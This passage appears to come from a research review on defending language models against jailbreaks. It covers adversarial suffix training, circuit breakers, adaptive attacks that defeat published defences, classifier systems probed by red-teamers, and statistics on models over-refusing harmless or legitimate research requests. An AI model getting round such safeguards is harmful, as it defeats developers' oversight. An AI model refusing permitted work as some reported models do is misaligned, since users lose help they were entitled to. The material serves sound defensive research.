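R2D2 did better than circuit breakers against adversarial suffixes, which were used in its training, and against requests in other languages, but worse in almost every other test. Circuit breakers also reduced the model's ability much less. The MT-Bench score was 7.60 for the original model, 7.53 with circuit breakers and 6.00 for R2D2. On Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers lowered the average attack success rate from 38.1% to 3.8%, and the MT-Bench score fell from 8.05 to 8.00.

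### From short suffixes to long ones

An attacker can always use a longer suffix than the ones in training. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, studied how much this matters. They analysed a simplified transformer that reads a series of N worked examples and predicts the answer to a new one. The attacker adds further examples at the end and can alter each of them by a limited amount. If training uses suffixes of m examples and the attacker uses M, the upper limit on the model's error includes a term that grows in proportion to

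N² · M² / m⁴

The term stays the same as long as √M/m does, so if the attacker's suffix becomes four times as long, the training suffix only has to become twice as long. This doesn't guarantee that a real model will be robust, because the result concerns an upper limit, which also contains terms that the training length doesn't reduce.

Experiments on five open models mostly supported this relationship. Fu and colleagues trained each model on suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked it with suffixes of 5 to 120. When training and testing used the same kind of search, the attack success rate rose with √M/m on every model, with correlations above 0.7. The relationship was less consistent for other search methods. For some of these, training had already cut the success rate almost to zero, which left little variation to explain.

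Training on 20-token adversarial suffixes cut the success rate of suffixes of up to 120 tokens by at least 30% on every model. It took 13.8 hours on Vicuna-7B, compared with 20.4 hours for 50-token suffixes. The trained models gave worse answers than before, though still about as good as those of an older OpenAI model.

### Does protection reach beyond the training attacks?

This limit on image classifiers applies only partly to language models. R2D2 resisted suffixes much better than it resisted PAIR. When Fu and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B on adversarial suffixes, PAIR's success rate fell from 84% to between 42% and 55%, but it didn't fall steadily as the training suffixes grew longer. Protection sometimes extended much further than the image results would suggest. Training the same model on meaningless 20-token suffixes cut the success rate of DeepInception, a readable jailbreak based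 on nested stories, from 76% to zero. Training on perturbed embeddings, without any text attacks, also protected against text attacks.

One likely reason is that the two kinds of training teach different things. Mazeika and colleagues describe adversarial training for classifiers as making a network's output smoother, so that small changes to the input have little effect. The correct label varies between images, and the network has to learn this stability for every class. With jailbreaks, the correct response to every attacked request is a refusal, so training can restrict what the model writes, whatever the prompt looks like. This can protect against unfamiliar attacks, but it can also cause over-refusal, as it did in R2D2.

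The disadvantage is that nobody can say exactly which attacks the training covers. For an image, the set of allowed changes Δ(x) might contain every change of up to 8/255 per pixel, and low loss over the whole set means robustness to all of them. A harmful request can arrive in any wording, language or fictional setting, and researchers haven't agreed on a set that includes them all. Perturbed embeddings are a convenient substitute, but low loss on them doesn't guarantee robustness to readable jailbreaks. PAIR, which generates such jailbreaks, still succeeded 77.5% of the time on Mistral-7B.

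Discrete text also makes the inner maximisation much harder. With images, a few small shifts are enough to find a strong attack, but even R2D2's shortened search took 2,570 passes through the model for each update to a suffix. Researchers therefore train language models on brief searches or on substitutes for text, although weak training attacks gave image networks little real protection. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT, a newer method that adds some text attacks to training on perturbed embeddings and takes about as long as using perturbed embeddings alone.

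### Are universal jailbreaks easier to train against?

The inequality of Mummadi and colleagues holds for any set of permitted changes, including suffixes. An attacker who can choose a new suffix for each request does at least as well as one who has to reuse one. Training that stops individually chosen suffixes must therefore stop universal ones from the same set.

It is less clear whether universal jailbreaks are much easier to stop in practice. The results for Vicuna suggest they might be, because training eliminated DeepInception, which reuses one scenario for every request, but not PAIR, which adapts to each request. But the two attacks differ in many other ways. AnchorRep, a defence that changes a model's representations of harmful requests, also made suffixes far less universal. Nobody seems to have repeated the shared training of Mummadi and colleagues on language models by fitting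 each suffix to a group of requests and varying the group's size.

Adversarial training also makes the surviving image attacks visible and similar to their target, but this result doesn't carry over directly to language models. A suffix is visible from the start, and it has no size limit that training could force the attacker to exceed. It also doesn't have to add signs of a compliant answer, because it can weaken refusal by drawing attention away from the request. Readable jailbreaks such as PAIR's often survive training on suffixes, probably because the training didn't include them rather than because it forced attackers to write something meaningful.

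### Attackers who adapt

Defences for language models need testing against attackers who adapt to them just as much as defences for image classifiers do. Zou and colleagues reported that attacks using unlimited embedding perturbations succeeded against circuit breakers only 15.7% of the time on Mistral-7B and 9.6% on Llama-3-8B. Such low rates for an unlimited attack suggest, by the rule of Athalye and colleagues, that the attack searched poorly. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, changed a few details of the attack and reached 100%. This shows that the original test overstated the defence, though not that text attacks would do as well, since an ordinary user can't alter embeddings. Xhonneux and colleagues tested their own models with unlimited perturbations, which broke all of them, as a working attack should.

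*The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper from October 2025, reported that adaptive attacks defeated most of the published language-model defences it examined.

A failed attack is even weaker evidence of robustness for text than for images, because the search is slower and less reliable and may miss a jailbreak that exists. The slow search also keeps tests small. Xhonneux and colleagues used 40 harmful requests, and an attack that works on 5% of requests would fail on all 40 about 13% of the time. Most of the success rates in these studies come from standard attacks that the researchers chose in advance, so they are best read as lower bounds on what an attacker could achieve. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra are more demanding because they are adaptive.

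## Does safety fine-tuning face the same trade-off between robustness and accuracy?

Making an image classifier more robust usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. When Park and colleagues used adversarial training on a ResNet-18, its accuracy under attack rose from less than 1% to 59.8%, but its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 95.7% to 86.7%.

Adversarial safety training also makes some language models refuse harmless requests or lose general ability. No training method can avoid these problems if a robust model has to give up brittle features that help with ordinary inputs. Robust models provably have to do this in some artificial tasks. In language models, most of the measured problems seem to have other causes, and developers have reduced them. A real trade-off remains for requests whose harmfulness depends on who is asking.

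### A trade-off that no classifier can avoid

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task with two equally common labels, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

strong feature = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

each weak feature = ηy + independent noise with standard deviation 1

Like the background pixels in the earlier invented example, the weak features are useful only together. The average of d weak features is right more than 99% of the time if η is at least 3/√d, so with 10,000 features, η can be as small as 0.03.

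Now suppose an adversary can change every feature by 2η, or 0.06. This hardly affects the strong feature, which is always 1 or −1. But it moves the average of each weak feature from ηy to −ηy, so the weak features look exactly as they would for the opposite label. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with an accuracy of at least 1 − δ on ordinary inputs then has an accuracy under attack of at most

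δ · p / (1 − p)

For p = 0.95, this bound is 19δ, so a classifier that is right on 99% of ordinary inputs can be right on at most 19% of attacked ones.

Counting 10,000 inputs shows why. The strong feature is wrong on 500 of them, where it usually conflicts with the weak features. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes at most 100 mistakes, so it must follow the weak features on at least 400 of those 500 inputs, or 80%. When the adversary reverses the weak features, they conflict with the strong feature on the 9,500 inputs where it is right. The classifier cannot distinguish these conflicts from the earlier ones, so it still follows the weak features at least 80% of the time and gets at least 7,600 inputs wrong. On the remaining 500, both the strong and weak features point to the wrong label. A classifier that answered against all its features to get these right would make far more mistakes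 on ordinary inputs than it avoided under attack. That leaves at most 1,900 correct answers, or 19%.

A classifier that gives up some ordinary accuracy can be much more accurate under attack. A classifier with 96% ordinary accuracy can be right at most 76% of the time under attack, whereas one that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attack. More training data would not remove this trade-off, because it is part of the task.

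The adversary in this proof makes the same change to every input with the same label, so the trade-off holds even when the attacker has only one fixed perturbation per class. Tsipras and colleagues also point out that any classifier trained in the ordinary way on this task will rely on the weak features, so the attack transfers between classifiers.

### Do real images force the trade-off?

Real networks show a similar pattern. On CIFAR-10, Tsipras and colleagues' ordinary network correctly classified 92.2% of clean images but less than 1% under each attack in the table. The table's other figures are for networks trained and tested with the same limit on perturbation size.

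| Largest change per pixel | Clean images, after adversarial training | Under attack, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.6% | 69.9% |
| 4/255 | 86.5% | 57.8% |
| 8/255 | 79.6% | 41.9% |

Including clean images in the training recovered some accuracy on clean images but lost some robustness. At the largest limit, accuracy on clean images rose to 84.7% and accuracy under attack fell to 37.6%. On handwritten digits, however, adversarial training against small changes did not measurably reduce accuracy on clean images, and it improved that accuracy when training images were scarce.

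The main objection is that photographs differ from the artificial task. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how close images from different classes come to each other, excluding a few duplicate or very noisy images. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference at any one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Images | Usual attack size | Smallest distance between classes |
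|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| House numbers | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| ImageNet, broad classes | 0.005 | 0.180 |

If images from different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier that gives each image the label of the nearest class is perfectly accurate, even when the images are changed by less than r. A changed image is still less than r from its original and more than r from every image in any other class. All four datasets meet this condition for the perturbation sizes used in the usual attacks.

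Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. However, data from the theorem's own task would also pass their test. With 10,000 weak features, two examples with different labels will almost certainly differ by more than 2 in at least one feature, because their noise is independent. That difference is over 30 times the size of the attack, yet the theorem still holds. A wide gap between the images in a collection means that some function fits those images robustly, but it doesn't mean that anyone could learn a function that also works on new images. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't guarantee perfect results beyond the images they measured.

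Their training results are better evidence that current methods fall short of what is possible. An adversarially trained network was right on about 93% of attacked CIFAR-10 training images but only 43.5% of attacked test images, which means that much of what it had learned did not carry over to new images. The researchers then added dropout, a standard way to reduce overfitting by randomly switching off parts of the network during training. With one variant of adversarial training on images of house numbers, dropout raised accuracy on clean images from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. Because both rose together, this network had not yet reached any point where improving one must lower the other.

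More data may help for the same reason. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning for one simple kind of data, whatever the training method or type of model. They found a similar gap on real images. A shortfall caused by too little data shrinks as the training set grows, unlike the one in Tsipras and colleagues' theorem. Real networks may have both, and nobody has established how much of the lost accuracy would remain with unlimited data.

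People recognise photographs well and ignore faint noise, which also suggests that a classifier could be both accurate and robust. But Tsipras and colleagues note that networks score higher than people on some image datasets, possibly because they use brittle features that people ignore.

### What the theorem implies for refusals

A jailbreaker attacks only harmful requests, so the theorem needs a small change before it applies to refusals. Suppose one sign of harm is hard to fake and gives the right answer with probability p, for harmful and harmless requests alike. Suppose also that an attacker can make everything else about a harmful request look harmless. The same argument then gives

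share of attacked requests refused ≤ p / (1 − p) × share of harmless requests refused

This is because an attacked request whose hard-to-fake sign is right looks the same as a harmless request whose hard-to-fake sign is wrong, so a model that refuses the first will also refuse the second.

With p = 0.95, a model that refuses 1% of harmless requests can refuse at most 19% of attacked ones. With p = 0.999, a model can refuse 99.9% of attacked requests while refusing only 0.1% of harmless ones. The trade-off may therefore be severe or negligible, depending on how reliably a model can recognise harm from signs that an attacker can't change.

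### Measuring over-refusal

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). It also contains 200 unsafe questions for contrast, mostly made by changing a few words in the safe ones. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-2-Chat, with its original system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. When asked where to buy a can of coke, it replied as if the question were about drugs.

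Removing the system prompt cut full refusals to 14%. Mistral-7B fully refused only 0.8% of the safe questions but answered some of the most unsafe ones. Adding a safety prompt raised its refusals of safe questions to 9.6%. GPT-4 did best overall, fully refusing all but one of the unsafe questions and 6.4% of the safe ones, mostly those about the private details of fictional characters.

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) ran a larger test on 32 models. Its 80,000 safe prompts are harmful requests that one language model rewrote to be safe and three other models checked. About 1,000 of them form a hard set, which several leading models had refused. Across the 32 models, the rank correlation between refusal rates on these hard prompts and on openly harmful ones was 0.89.

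This correlation concerns a different trade-off from the one in the theorem. The harmful prompts in Cui and colleagues' comparison were not jailbreaks, so the correlation compares how often models wrongly refuse harmless requests with how often they wrongly answer openly harmful ones. Any model that can't reliably tell the two apart can make fewer errors of one kind by making more of the other. The theorem concerns the accuracy a model loses by becoming resistant to attacks, and a model could refuse every openly harmful request but still answer one when an adversarial suffix is added.

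Newer models have generally refused fewer safe prompts than their predecessors. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, found the older over-refusal tests close to saturated for six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists refusal rates for three open-weight models on 100,000 real user prompts, with 2.3% for Beam, 2.7% for Nemotron 3 Ultra and 4.3% for GPT-OSS-120B. Some of those refusals were probably correct, because the collection may still contain harmful requests.

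Specialists can have many legitimate requests refused. In *RefusalBench* (2026), three models refused more than half of the biology requests written to be legitimate research. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of these requests but only 51.9% of borderline ones. A model that could identify risk accurately would have refused a larger share of the borderline requests, so GPT-5.5 was probably responding to something else in the wording.

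### Which cues would a robust model have to give up?

In Tsipras and colleagues' task, the brittle features make a classifier more accurate on ordinary inputs, whereas the cues behind over-refusal often make a model less accurate on them. Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals they found to "lexical overfitting", in which a model reacts too strongly to particular words. A word such as "kill" may predict harm in the fine-tuning data, but a model that relies on it will refuse harmless questions and may miss harmful ones phrased differently. Relying less on the word could therefore reduce both kinds of error.

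In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for such cues in the fine-tuning data. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from harmful training requests while keeping as much of the rest as possible. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally. They call the harmless remainder a "refusal trigger". Before safety fine-tuning, an uncensored version of Llama-3-8B refused 3.6% of the triggers. After fine-tuning on a mixture of refusals and ordinary harmless instructions, it refused 71.4% of the triggers and 45.4% of versions that kept only their general idea.

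They then replaced about 22,000 general instructions in the fine-tuning data with 248 harmless examples built from the triggers. In the table, a request counts as answered if the reply contains no standard refusal phrase.

| Harmless examples in the fine-tuning data | Harmful requests answered | General questions refused | School maths problems refused | OR-Bench hard set refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
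| No safety fine-tuning | 85.7% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 16.8% |
| General instructions | 1.4% | 57.2% | 95.8% | 99.9% |
| Built from the triggers | 8.0% | 21.1% | 1.0% | 59.2% |

The model may have refused maths problems because it had learned to tell the two training collections apart by some general difference, such as style, and treated anything unlike the general instructions as a reason to refuse. This is more likely than the problems being refused for wording they share with harmful requests. When the harmless examples closely match the harmful ones, harm is the main difference left to learn. The matched examples greatly reduced over-refusal but let through a few more harmful requests, and the model still refused more harmless requests than before safety fine-tuning. Xue and colleagues tested openly harmful requests in this table, so it doesn't show how well the model would resist a suffix.

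Other work also suggests that over-refusal depends on how developers fine-tune models. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that over-refusal appears early in safety fine-tuning, because training on a harmful prompt also strongly affects how the model responds to similar-looking harmless prompts. Two models learned to refuse more than 90% of harmful prompts but also refused over 20% of the similar-looking harmless ones. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates training answers into the refusal and the explanation for it, and finds that formulaic openings make models more sensitive to superficial cues. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning mainly changes the first few words of a reply.

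Ignoring brittle signs that a request is harmless could reduce accuracy more, although some can be ignored with little loss. If a model uses a request for a numbered list as a sign that it should comply, but can also detect dangerous content directly, ignoring the format barely reduces its accuracy. Yin, Han and Li's experiments suggest that part of this direct detection often still works during an attack. The theorem's premise therefore probably doesn't hold for most clearly harmful requests, because a better sign is available that an attacker can't easily remove.

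The premise is much more plausible when the same help can be legitimate or harmful. Suppose 900 security testers and 100 criminals ask for the same hacking technique. At first, 80% of the testers say they have permission, and 5% of the criminals falsely say so. A model that helps anyone who claims permission helps 720 testers and 5 criminals. Once all the criminals learn to make the claim, it helps all 100 of them. If the model then ignores the claim, it has to help everyone or no one, because nothing else in the text distinguishes the two groups. Further training on the text can't change that, so telling them apart would require other information, which identity checks could provide.

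### The safety tax on reasoning

Safety fine-tuning can also make a model worse at tasks unrelated to harm, an effect researchers call the alignment tax or safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, as the drop in reasoning performance from before to after safety training, with any improvement counted as no tax.

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the drop in reasoning accuracy on s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training Qwen-32B-Instruct to reason. Huang's team fine-tuned it for five passes through 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe answers. In one version of the data, each answer had a short, fixed chain of thought followed by a refusal. In the other, taken from the SafeChain collection, the chains of thought were long. The team measured reasoning accuracy as the average over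 two mathematics tests and a test of graduate-level science.

| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After long SafeChain answers | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on short refusals made the model much safer but lowered its accuracy below what it had been before reasoning training. This suggests that the model had learned to stop reasoning after a few words, even on mathematics problems. A useful control would have been to fine-tune it on 1,000 harmless questions with equally short chains of thought. If accuracy fell as much, the loss would come from the format of the examples, not from safety training.

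Results for other models also make it unlikely that safety and reasoning trade off at a fixed rate. On LIMO-32B, SafeChain reduced accuracy on the science test from 49.5% to 41.4%, while harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. On a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the same data reduced accuracy by just one point, though harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. SafeChain's answers came from a related DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues suggest that training data similar to a model's own writing may do less damage.

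Researchers have since tried several ways to reduce the tax. SAVeR² trains models on moderately difficult examples, with rewards for answers that a program can check. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes other methods, including one that, during safety training, freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that earlier methods had reduced the tax but left a slight loss.

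None of this resembles the mechanism in Tsipras and colleagues' theorem, where a classifier becomes less accurate because it gives up features that help with the same task. A reasoning model doesn't need brittle signs of harm to do algebra, so losing them wouldn't make it worse at mathematics. More probably, fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples has overwritten something useful.

### Moving the decision to a separate classifier

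Developers can avoid changing the main model by having separate classifiers check its conversations. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe such a system from Anthropic. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content, and had a language model generate training examples from it. One classifier checks the user's request. Another reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop the output at any point.

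In more than 3,000 estimated hours of testing their first version, nobody found a jailbreak that got sufficiently detailed answers to all ten target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But that version would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

An improved version that targeted chemical weapons content increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to less than 5%. Most of the drop in refusals from the first version came from better training and more carefully chosen thresholds, but part came from a narrower constitution. With the original constitution, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic. The human testers attacked only the first version, so their results don't measure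 the improved version's robustness.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced these drawbacks further. Their final system starts with a linear probe on the main model's own activations, which uses very little compute. If the probe flags an exchange, as it did for about 5.5% of traffic, a separate language model also checks it. The next table compares the systems they tested. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

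| System | Computing cost, relative to the first row | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

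The final system clearly saves computation, but it is not clearly more robust than the previous system. Testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on the final system. If vulnerabilities were as frequent as in the system in the third row, testers would still have about a 50% chance of finding one or none in that many attempts. They found no universal jailbreak for the final system, but experts working outside the reward programme had used substantial effort and automated tools to find some for the system in the third row.

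The low refusal rates suggest that, in these fields, a classifier can recognise most attacks from signs that are hard to fake. One reason may be that it also reads the answer. The designers of circuit breakers reasoned that a successful attack must produce a harmful answer, however the attack begins. Disguising the answer can also make it less useful. Two attacks that got around the older classifiers cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a hard science test from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. An image perturbation causes no comparable loss for the attacker.

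Using the main model's activations also seems to help. The probe and the separate classifiers tended to make different mistakes, so combining the probe with a separate classifier worked better than combining two separate classifiers. This is further evidence that a model can contain information about harm that it doesn't fully use when refusing requests.

Separate classifiers don't change the main model's reasoning, and developers can adjust the threshold for refusal without retraining. But developers still have to choose between blocking more attacks and refusing fewer harmless requests, and mistaken refusals are more common in some subjects than in others. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, and Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more for questions about chemistry than for traffic in general.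 If one request in 200 concerned a restricted field and all the mistaken refusals were among those requests, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean refusing one in ten of them.
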